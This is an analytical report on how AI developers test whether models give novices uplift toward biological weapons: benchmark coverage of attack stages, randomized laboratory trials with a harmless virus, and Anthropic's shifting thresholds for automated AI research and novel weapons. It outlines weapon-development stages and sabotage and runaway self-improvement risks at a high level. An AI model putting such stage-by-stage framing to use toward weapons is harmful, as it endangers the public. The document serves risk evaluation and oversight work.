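DRYLAB-Bench also fits OpenAI's Critical level better than the novice threshold. The benchmark is about altering biological molecules to make them more harmful. The novice threshold concerns known threats, while the Critical level covers experts who develop new ones.

### Which stages the tests cover

OpenAI's system cards have used five broad stages for biological questions: ideation (deciding what to do), acquisition (getting the material), magnification (producing more of it), formulation (preparing it for use) and release. The audit table crosses these stages with five kinds of demand. The placements are only illustrative, because they are based on published descriptions of the suites, and trained raters with access to every item would put many items in several cells.

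| Stage | Factual knowledge | Troubleshooting | Planning | Computer-based design | Hands-on work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation | WMDP, B3 | Not applicable | B3 | DRYLAB-Bench | Not applicable |
| Acquisition | WMDP, B3 | LAB-Bench, VCT | B3, Anthropic's planning trial | LAB-Bench, ABC-Bench | ABC-Bench's robot experiment, in part |
| Magnification | WMDP, B3 | LAB-Bench, VCT, B3 | B3 | Empty | Empty |
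| Formulation | B3 | Empty | B3 | Empty | Empty |
| Release | B3 | Empty | B3 | Empty | Empty |

The cells with the most suites are in the upper left, where tests of knowledge and troubleshooting cover the early, laboratory-based stages. Eight cells are empty, including most of the column for hands-on work. Another six contain only B3, which covers only bacteria. Without B3, the rows for formulation and release would have no public suite. The gap at release matters less for OpenAI's threshold, which ends at creation, than for Anthropic's and Google's.

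A cell can be empty for good reason, because questions about formulation and release are among the most dangerous to write down. A developer may also have unpublished tests that would fill the cell. OpenAI's long-form questions have covered all five stages, but the company publishes too little about them to classify them by kind of demand.

The five stages also leave out two of Ackerman and colleagues' categories, enhancing an attack's effects and avoiding discovery. Together these contain 18 of the 117 tasks but only 125 of the 1,361 questions. The shortage of questions is partly deliberate, because the researchers removed those that would apply equally to other kinds of terrorism, although a novice would still need the answers. Ackerman and colleagues avoided calling their scheme a chain because they found that attackers could move back and forth between stages or take alternative routes.

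Their experts labelled each task as either essential to an attack or merely helpful, which no other suite's makers report doing. An evaluator needs such labels to argue that a model's failures place it below a threshold. The researchers share the full list of tasks only with people they have vetted, since it could serve as a blueprint for an attack. A developer could still use the labels internally and publish, for each stage, how many essential tasks it tested and how many the model failed.

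A total score can't show whether a model would give novices meaningful assistance. Ackerman and colleagues imagine a model that fails 75% of the questions on tacit knowledge, but whose answers to the other 25% happen to give fairly complete instructions for one task. An evaluator who looked only at the average would underestimate the risk. An evaluator could also overestimate the risk if twenty questions all depend on the same piece of knowledge, because a model that learns it gains twenty marks for one new ability.

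*The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on SecureBio's work, recommends that evaluators design each test to measure one specific capability, then combine the tests into a suite. This makes gaps easier to see if someone compares the suite with the whole risk pathway. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes ABC-Bench's three tasks as "a slice of the risk pathway".

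### Tests in system cards, and Epoch AI's review

Developers choose from these public suites and add their own tests. Ho and Berg examined the biological evaluations of eight companies in June 2025. Anthropic reported ten for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI reported four for its o3 and o4-mini models. Automatically marked question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run any biological evaluations.

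The private tests are still hard for outsiders to judge, as OpenAI's biological passing scores for GPT-6 Astra showed. But Liu and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic now use ABC-Bench's tasks in their system cards, so readers at least have a public description of those tests.

Ho and Berg concluded that the evaluations didn't provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They thought a low score would have been reassuring, but a high score was ambiguous because benchmarks leave out so much of the real work. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4, because the company had claimed only that it couldn't rule the capability out. OpenAI reasoned similarly about Astra's cyber capabilities in August 2026.

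Sceptics object that laboratory work depends on manual skill that people acquire by practice, and that it needs equipment that is expensive and hard to buy unnoticed. Ho and Berg accept that the tests barely address either objection, but they don't treat the objections as decisive. Virologists don't seem to rank manual skill far above the other obstacles, and plenty of people already have access to a laboratory.

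Anthropic had conceded part of the criticism in advance. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, it wrote that it wasn't sure how uplift on an evaluation translates into real-world uplift, and that its best estimates came from a probabilistic model. It had also funded longer studies of tacit knowledge and laboratory skill. This is a fair answer about the limits of the evidence, but it doesn't address the complaint about secrecy, because knowing the range of scores in a trial would hardly help an attacker.

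Expert scores are a questionable threshold. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues that companies have begun to set their levels of concern so high that real virologists, who have the skills to do serious harm, would fall below them. On BioLP-bench, another test of laboratory procedures, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 34% and experts averaged 38%. A model that scores just below experts may still meet a threshold for helping novices, because helping a novice doesn't require expert skill.

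The virologists' average of 22.1% on the VCT supports the same point. They work in the field, so a low score doesn't mean that someone can't do the work. The questions are hard by design, so a cut score based on them would measure mastery of difficult cases, whereas a novice following a known route may need help mostly with ordinary ones.

As models improve, fewer test items give evaluators new information. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND. This statistical method from educational testing estimates how hard each item is and how sharply it separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. The study found that many biology tasks were no longer informative and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks, which theory links to real-world risk. NAEP's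 item mapping drops some items for a similar reason.

Removing the easy items makes a test suite better at ranking new models, but it can also make the suite match the threshold less closely. If a novice would need help with an easy step, that step belongs in the description even if every model can now do it. A developer could keep one set of tasks for checking coverage and a harder set for tracking progress.

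### What a question set can't test

Three parts of OpenAI's definition would stay untested even if every cell in the audit table were full.

In a question set, an expert rather than a novice has worked out what to ask, put it in the right terms and included the relevant details, which may be the hardest part for a beginner. Ackerman and colleagues reduced this problem by having people without biological training write some of the questions. In the pilot, they also asked their 15 experts to estimate how likely a general user would be to accept each answer instead of trying another prompt or looking elsewhere. This estimate is useful because an answer can't help someone who ignores it. But it is an expert's guess about a beginner, and a beginner may accept a wrong answer. If a model's answers are correct 80% of the time and a novice accepts all of them, the novice acts on a wrong answer one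 time in five, where an expert might have noticed the mistake.

The tests also lack a counterfactual baseline. A model's score doesn't show what the same person would have achieved with 2021 tools. B3 excludes questions that were easy to answer without AI, which provides a rough comparison. This works for single facts, but less well for a project lasting months, in which a person with a search engine might eventually find every answer. Ackerman and colleagues count saving a lot of time as uplift in its own right, but a set of separate questions can't show how much time a novice would save overall.

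The remaining part is completion, since to "create" a threat means finishing a physical job. Of these suites, ABC-Bench comes closest to testing this, with its robot experiment. Liu and colleagues had o4-mini write programs for a laboratory robot to assemble harmless DNA, and all three attempts worked. The model did better with the real robot than in the simulator, probably because it received error messages and corrected its programs until they ran. But the experiment covered only one step, and a person set out the materials, described the layout to the model and passed on the error messages.

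These results alone don't support a claim about attacks. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* tries to turn capability results into risk estimates with a simple model that uses historical cases, expert judgment and forecasts based on comparable events. Such a model makes its assumptions visible, so critics can change one and see how the estimate changes, but it can't supply missing measurements. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) called for more precise threat models and for experiments with clear controls and realistic conditions. For the novice threshold, such an experiment would put beginners in a laboratory with harmless materials and give only some of them the AI system.

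## Trials that measure what novices can do with AI help

An uplift trial randomly assigns beginners to work with or without an AI system and compares their results. The groups should otherwise be alike, so a large difference between them is probably due to the AI. Epoch AI's reviewers thought that trials with physical work were probably needed to answer the sceptics' objections about laboratory skill. The largest public trial of that kind appeared in February 2026.

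### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The researchers gave 77 of them internet access and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. The other 76 had only internet access, with chatbots and AI-written search results blocked.

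Participants worked alone in a laboratory for four hours a day on five tasks that together imitated the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to find a method and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

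The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI and five without it completed all three.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (preliminary) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
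| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

(Some of the single-task percentages are worked out from the published differences and ratios.)

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance, and the AI group also reached that goal about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference on this task was significant, with 80% of the AI group succeeding compared with 62.5% of the control group. This is weak evidence, because Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without correcting for multiple comparisons, and leaving out people who dropped out can make the randomly assigned groups less comparable.

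The AI group did better more consistently on partial progress. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the last step of a task has usually passed the earlier ones, so the 22 comparisons largely involve the same people.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI help multiplies a novice's success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any benefit. This estimate uses far more of the data than the main outcome does, but it deserves less trust than a planned analysis because the researchers added it after they knew that completions were rare.

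### What nine completions can show

With only nine completions of the core tasks, the main result depends on a few people. Four more successes in the AI group would have changed the ratio from 0.79 to 1.58. The interval of 0.24 to 2.62 is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. (The per-task estimate has the same upper limit by coincidence.) If completions had been ten times as common, at 40 of 77 and 50 of 76, the same ratio would have had an interval of roughly 0.60 to 1.03, which excludes a doubling.

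The tasks were harder than the researchers and forecasters expected. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and recruited enough people to have a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Before the study, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it, and the AI group's actual success rate was about a fifth of its forecast.

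The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 at the success rates that occurred. An odds ratio is one group's odds (successes per failure) divided by the other's. When success is rare, an odds ratio of 2 is nearly the same as a doubled success rate. According to the formula the researchers used to plan the trial, they would have needed about 350 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

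Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* claims only "some confidence there was not a large effect". That seems right if "large" means what the planners had in mind, a gain of more than twenty percentage points.

### Trials of written plans

Anthropic has asked participants for a plan instead of laboratory work, giving them up to two days to draft one for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used basic internet resources, and another also had Claude without its safeguards. In a comparison of developers' safety practices, the Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that the Claude 4 trial had groups of eight to ten contractors and that the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. The institute found no such trial at six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

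*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the results in a table of past trials as 2.53-fold uplift for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70-fold for Claude Sonnet 4. These are ratios of marks, so with the 25% internet baseline that Ho and Berg reported, they imply average marks of about 63% and 43%. A plan that earns 63% of the marks may still lack an essential step, and the average doesn't show how many people, if any, wrote a plan that would work.

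In 2026, Anthropic evaluated Claude Mythos Preview by counting critical failures, meaning serious mistakes, in virology protocols that participants wrote with its help. Participants averaged 4.3 critical failures with that model and 6.6 with the older Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody produced a complete protocol. Counting failures is a better match for a threshold about creating a weapon because it tests whether the plan would work.

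A small trial in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) had a more basic problem, which is that it had no group working without a model. Reflection, an AI developer, gave novices five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, each using either its own Beam model or a rival called Kimi K3. Graders looked for 14 elements that a workable protocol needs. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. But if both models helped equally, there would be no difference between the groups, however much the models helped. Low marks in both groups would have been better evidence for the conclusion. Reflection acknowledges that the study was too small for statistical significance, and it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

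### Computer tasks and earlier studies

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect. They gave 57 novices biology problems that can be done at a computer, drawn from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to over 17% with mid-2025 models. They describe the assisted novices as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy was about three and a half times as high.

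On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while expert virologists scored 22%. The novice results rest on few people. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered all the questions in six of the eight sets, alternating between working with and without AI. Some participants in the study had experience testing language models, which an ordinary novice wouldn't have.

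On one of the eight sets, a long virology design task, novices showed no gain from AI, scoring 53% with it and 58% without it. Both groups had received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to search the literature. If so, much of the models' contribution on the other sets may have been finding the right source.

The 2024 studies used models that are now far out of date. RAND had 15 teams plan attacks, some using only the internet and some also using a language model, and found no significant difference between them (p = 0.64). According to Hong and colleagues, an OpenAI study that year also tested planning and information retrieval rather than laboratory skill. Anthropic found no significant uplift from Claude 3, but its 30 participants were experts.

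Before the Active Site trial, laboratory studies were very small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists one by Anthropic with eight participants, which found no evidence of uplift, and another with ten, in which the trend favoured AI. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot with Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never done laboratory work. They warn that such studies are hard to do well and can take months to plan and run.

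### Matching the trials to the threshold

OpenAI's High threshold concerns how much a model helps people with a basic relevant technical background create a known threat, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021. Each trial can be checked against those words, much as Webb's raters check a test item.

| Trial | Participants | Comparison group | Outcome | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
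| Hong and colleagues | 153 beginners, half from biological fields | Internet without AI | Physical tasks with a harmless virus | Mid-2025 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Groups of 8–10 contractors | Basic internet | Written acquisition plan | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
| Reflection | A small group of novices | Another AI model | Written laboratory plan | Late 2026 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices, 47 of them with science or engineering backgrounds | Internet without AI | Answers and designs on a computer | Mid-2025 |
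| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Internet | Written plan | Unnamed |

The biology students in the Active Site trial fit OpenAI's description of a novice well. The participants from the humanities fit it poorly, as do the philosophy graduates in the study by Zhang and colleagues. The programmers in that study have a technical background, but it may not be relevant. None of the trials used a 2021 baseline. The control group in the Active Site trial comes close, but four more years of online guides and videos probably made it a little stronger.

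Hong and colleagues measured whether participants completed physical steps, which is the closest any of these trials came to measuring the creation of a threat. But they supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, and participants didn't have to carry the product of one task into the next, so the 6.6% success rate probably overstates what a similar novice would achieve alone. A determined attacker, however, could spend longer than eight weeks of part-time work and might have accomplices.

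The models in both large trials were out of date by the time the results appeared. That is partly why Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) calls the laboratory results "ambiguous".

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, advises against directly comparing uplift estimates from written, computer-based and laboratory studies. The headline figures of 4.16 and 1.42, for example, can't be meaningfully averaged, because one is a ratio of the odds of a correct answer and the other is a ratio of success rates on physical tasks. The review also recommends reporting uplift separately for different kinds of user. A well-resourced state programme, for instance, may gain little in relative terms because it is already capable, but a modest improvement there could matter more than a doubling among amateurs.

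### From a ratio to a decision

Suppose one AI system raises novices' success rate from 1% to 2%, and another raises it from 30% to 60%. Both provide 2-fold uplift.

| | From 1% to 2% | From 30% to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Extra successes per 100 people who try | 1 | 30 |
| Odds ratio | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Chance that at least one of ten people succeeds | From 10% to 18% | From 97% to 99.99% |
| People needed per group for a 90% chance of detecting the rise | About 2,500 | About 43 |

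The ratio doesn't show the difference in extra successes, but the number of extra successes can mislead too. If ten people are trying and a single success would be a catastrophe, the first system nearly doubles the chance of catastrophe. The second hardly changes it, because catastrophe was already almost certain. Which system needs stricter safeguards depends on how many people would try and how much damage each success would do, neither of which a trial measures.

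Few novices succeed at the physical work that best matches the threshold, so a trial of that work needs thousands of participants to detect a doubling in their success rate. Developers can run a small trial with an easier task, but the result is weaker evidence about whether a model has reached the threshold.

A trial can be much more useful if the developer decides beforehand what gain would count as "meaningful". In the Active Site trial, the 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from 9.9 percentage points fewer successes with AI to 6.9 points more. If a developer had set its level at a gain of 10 percentage points, the trial would be decent evidence that mid-2025 models were below it, at least for those tasks. If the developer had instead chosen a doubling of the success rate, the trial would not settle whether the models had reached that level, because its interval for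 the ratio of success rates extends to 2.62.

A ratio for one task also can't be used as the ratio for a whole project. If AI help multiplied the success rate by 1.42 at each of three successive, independent steps, it would multiply the success rate for the whole sequence by 1.42³, or about 2.9. Hong and colleagues estimated a ratio of only 1.32 for the three core tasks together, so their data show no sign of such compounding.

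### Why high test scores didn't produce more successful novices

Zhang and colleagues report that by 2025 the best model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Yet novices who spent eight weeks with models of that generation completed the core laboratory tasks no more often than novices without them. Both results could be correct, and there are several possible explanations.

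Laboratory work may depend on manual skill that text can't convey. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests they needed to see things done. But the results for growing cells count against a simple version of this explanation. The planners had expected that task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of novices managed it with the internet alone. AI help also came closest to a significant effect on this task.

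The models may have given bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 reanalysis from SecureBio and RAND by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, makes a good case for this. It reexamines the DNA task, which has a planning stage that people can do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but only 12 of them succeeded in the laboratory, which looked like a failure of hands-on skill. However, many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and their notebooks showed that they used them. Only 29 had both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate at the bench could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

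A 41% success rate still means that most of the well-prepared novices failed, so hands-on skill mattered too. The people who planned correctly may also have been more able, in which case others given the same plan would do worse. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so the trial is a poor guide to what novices could do with current models.

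Novices may also fail to get the best out of a model. On most of the test sets in the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone did better than novices using them. On LAB-Bench, for example, models scored about 61% and assisted novices 42%. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. Heavier users were no more successful at growing cells, but more use might still have helped, because people who are struggling probably ask more questions, which would hide a benefit.

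Finally, the main outcome may have been too coarse. It counted only people who completed all three core tasks, so it would miss the progress of someone who got much further with AI but ran out of time.

A trial with four groups of novices could separate these explanations. The first group would have only the internet, and the second would also have an AI model. The third would receive advice that an expert user had obtained from a model, and the fourth would receive a correct plan that human specialists had checked. If even the fourth group usually failed, hands-on skill would be the main obstacle. If the third group did much better than the second, that would suggest that novices used the model poorly. If the fourth did much better than the third, that would suggest that the model's advice was bad. Longer trials with partial outcomes chosen in advance would show whether the measure was too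 coarse. As in the Active Site trial, the tasks could all be harmless.

Researchers can do part of this work without new participants by giving newer models the questions that novices asked in 2025 and checking the answers. That would show whether the advice has improved, but not whether novices would follow it or could carry it out.

### Cost and speed

*BioTIER* (2026), which tests which biological questions models refuse to answer, argues that uplift trials are too slow, expensive and ethically constrained to replace tests of models. METR (2026) thinks cost is less of a barrier than people assume. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. However, a question set can be used to test every new model, while a trial covers only the models its participants used.

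Time is the harder constraint. The trial took a team of four more than a year, though METR expects later ones to go faster because researchers have learned how to run them. In an outside review of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR encouraged the company to scale up its evaluations with human participants. A developer that waited for a new model before recruiting anyone would get its results too late for the release decision. It could instead keep a laboratory, a set of harmless tasks and an up-to-date internet-only group ready, and recruit only the AI group when a model arrives. Comparing groups recruited at different times is less reliable than randomly assigning people to groups, but the results would at least apply to the model the developer is about to release.

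## Anthropic's thresholds for automated research and novel weapons, and their rewordings

Anthropic added a threshold for automated AI research to its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024 and has reworded it four times since. It added a threshold for advanced weapons in March 2025 and has rewritten that one twice. The company records these revisions in a changelog.

### Four rewordings of the research threshold

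The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the original threshold as covering AI systems that can "significantly advance AI development". A model could do that by taking over a lot of the work or by speeding up progress, and one doesn't guarantee the other. For example, a model might do everything a newly hired researcher does, but if the company is short of chips, its next model may still arrive no sooner.

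In March 2025, Anthropic split the threshold into two levels. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, quotes the wording. A model reached the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". It reached the upper level, AI R&D-5, if it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling means the combined growth of computing power and algorithmic efficiency. The model in the example would reach only the lower level.

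The February 2026 rewrite dropped the lower level and set a single threshold at the point where a model "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this was ambiguous, and in April Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it could mean either "doubling the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities" or "doubling the productivity of researchers". Anthropic had meant the first. If researchers got twice as much done but progress sped up by only 50%, the model would have reached the threshold on the productivity reading but not on the one Anthropic intended.

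Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026) set two alternative conditions for meeting the automated research threshold. The first was that models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The second was that progress was twice as fast as Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions", and that automation plausibly accounted for much of the doubling.

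Anthropic described the April edits in its public note as clarifications that didn't significantly change the substance, but acknowledged "some substantive changes" in the changelog. One of these changed the baseline from a historical period (2018–2024) to an estimate of what would be happening now without AI help.

That estimate raised the question of whether AI help that only offsets a slowdown should count as a doubling. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but AI help restores it. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, but no faster than before the shortage. The April wording could count this as a doubling. In July, Anthropic decided that it shouldn't count, because the two effects might go on cancelling each other out, and the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement. The pace must now also be double "the fastest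 rate of extended progress" that Anthropic has seen without significant AI contributions, measured over at least three model generations. A smaller edit to the same sentence requires greater acceleration to seem "likely", whereas in April it was enough that the trend "could lead" to it.

| Invented case | March 2025 | February 2026 | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model does all of a new researcher's work, but progress is no faster | Lower level | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
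| Researchers' output doubles, and progress speeds up by half | Unclear | Depends on the reading | Not reached | Not reached |
| AI help doubles a pace that would otherwise have halved | Unclear | Depends on the reading | Arguably reached | Not reached |

Zinner was still quoting the July wording in mid-November 2026. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic was by then considering another update, intended to preserve human control over its models' development.

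### Why doubled productivity isn't doubled progress

Anthropic explains a doubled rate with an example. If computing power grows 3-fold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, the effective scale-up is 3 × 3, or 9-fold. Two such years in a row give 9 × 9, so doubling the rate means an 81-fold scale-up in one year. (Doubling the multiplier would give only 18-fold.)

If AI doubles the rate at which researchers improve algorithms but computing power still grows 3-fold, algorithms become 9 times as efficient instead of 3 times, and the total is 27-fold. That is one and a half times the baseline rate, since log 27 / log 9 = 1.5. Reaching 81-fold without faster growth in computing power would require algorithms to become 27 times as efficient in a year, which is three times their usual rate of improvement.

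Even this assumes that doubling researchers' output doubles the rate at which algorithms improve. If ideas get harder to find, or experiments have to wait for chips, the rate might rise by only 40%. Algorithms would then become about 4.7 times as efficient, and the total gain would be 14-fold, or 1.2 times the baseline rate.

Researchers' output may also rise less than code output. One commenter discussing an essay by METR's Thomas Kwa on Anthropic's gains from AI said they could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often.

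METR's findings from inside Anthropic show that the two measures can differ widely. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the most capable internal model in autumn 2026 reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR estimated that model capabilities were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before. The 12-fold figure comes from informal polls and interviews and may well be inflated, but even a much lower figure would leave a large gap.

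### Why a pace has no tasks to sample

An alignment study needs a description that raters can divide into things a test-taker does. Anthropic could do this for the staffing test by listing everything its researchers did last quarter, giving a random sample of that work to a model and comparing the costs. OpenAI's High level for self-improvement, which refers to a research engineer's assistance, also describes a job that evaluators can break into tasks.

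The pace test describes the rate of progress of a company or a whole field over many months, not a job. That rate depends on chips, staff and data as well as on any model, so nobody can make doubling it a test item. A model could also pass every research task its evaluators wrote without speeding up progress, like the model that did a new researcher's work during a chip shortage.

The comparison is also hard to make, because Anthropic can't observe how fast it would have progressed in the same year without AI help. It has to estimate that rate, and two careful analysts could reach different estimates from the same records.

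Anthropic tracks its pace of progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores, so tasks enter the measurement indirectly. But the benchmarks sample what models can do, and the threshold concerns how quickly that is changing and why. METR limited its conclusion to "well specified tasks", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. If models are improving more slowly at vague, open-ended work, the index overstates overall progress. More benchmark questions would make each model's score more precise but wouldn't add models from which to estimate a trend.

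### The evidence Anthropic used instead

Anthropic at first relied heavily on task suites for AI research, but one system card reported that all of these suites were close to saturation, meaning that models scored near the maximum. The card also reported a staff survey in which the median heavy user claimed a twofold gain in productivity.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4.6 below AI R&D-4, but said that ruling out that level now required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It didn't want to rely on those judgments alone, so it had promised a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

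The broader Risk Report that Anthropic published that month relied on internal task suites, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, none of which the public could inspect, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people are poor at estimating their own gains from AI. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could accelerate research substantially before fully automating it. This objection is serious because a threshold about pace is meant to detect such acceleration.

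In September, Anthropic tried a more systematic measure, the R&D Automation Index, which put the share of its AI research work that Claude "leads" at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a critic cited the figure as a reason for alarm. But the index measures who does the work, which is closer to the staffing test than to the pace test, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If the 26% is mostly work that wasn't holding research up, progress could have barely sped up.

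The estimates in the August Risk Report came close to meeting the pace test. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and it added that exceeding two seemed "plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold, though METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models hadn't crossed it.

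METR's estimate of 1.9 has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the critical value of 2. The estimate compares progress since October 2025 with progress before it, while Anthropic's definition uses a slightly different comparison. METR attributed most, but not all, of the acceleration to AI. If AI accounts for two-thirds of the extra 0.9, for example, the rate without AI would be 1.3 times the old one, and the ratio would be about 1.5 (1.9 / 1.3). But if AI was already speeding up research before October 2025, the old rate is too high a baseline and the true ratio is larger. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR read the same findings and thought Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold.

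In its November system card, Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5.2 below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and wrote that the model didn't seem close to passing the staffing test. In a filing the next day, Anthropic declared the threshold met, relying on forecasts instead. The policy allows this, since Anthropic may "observe or expect" the doubling. Zinner considers the rule sensible because by the time benchmark scores show a faster trend, the research behind it is already done.

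But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a test result. The filing doesn't identify the future models or say how much acceleration Anthropic expects. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions included forecasts for future models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, and promised that Anthropic would report where it stands against its policy.

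### The threshold for novel weapons

The March 2025 version of this threshold covered models that could "substantially uplift" moderately resourced state programmes in developing weapons. In February 2026, Anthropic widened it from states to "threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the new wording, a model reached the threshold if it could "significantly help" them make and use chemical or biological weapons that might cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19.

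"Significantly help" could mean making experts faster or supplying expertise that a team lacks. In May 2026, Anthropic chose the second meaning. To reach the threshold, a model must now "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to developing novel weapons. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from top programmes. The model meets the threshold if this team could use it to do the whole job, from design to dissemination, but would have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists if it had only the best AI models of 2023.

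The revision also lowered the required damage, to consequences "comparable to or worse than" those of COVID-19. The two edits pull in opposite directions, as a pair of invented cases shows:

- A team that already employs a leading specialist uses a model to finish a year early, and its weapon could do far more damage than COVID-19. The February wording covers this model if saving a year counts as significant help. The May wording doesn't, because the team already had the scarce expertise.
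- A team without a specialist uses a model to produce a weapon about as damaging as COVID-19. This model reaches the threshold under the May wording but not under the February one.

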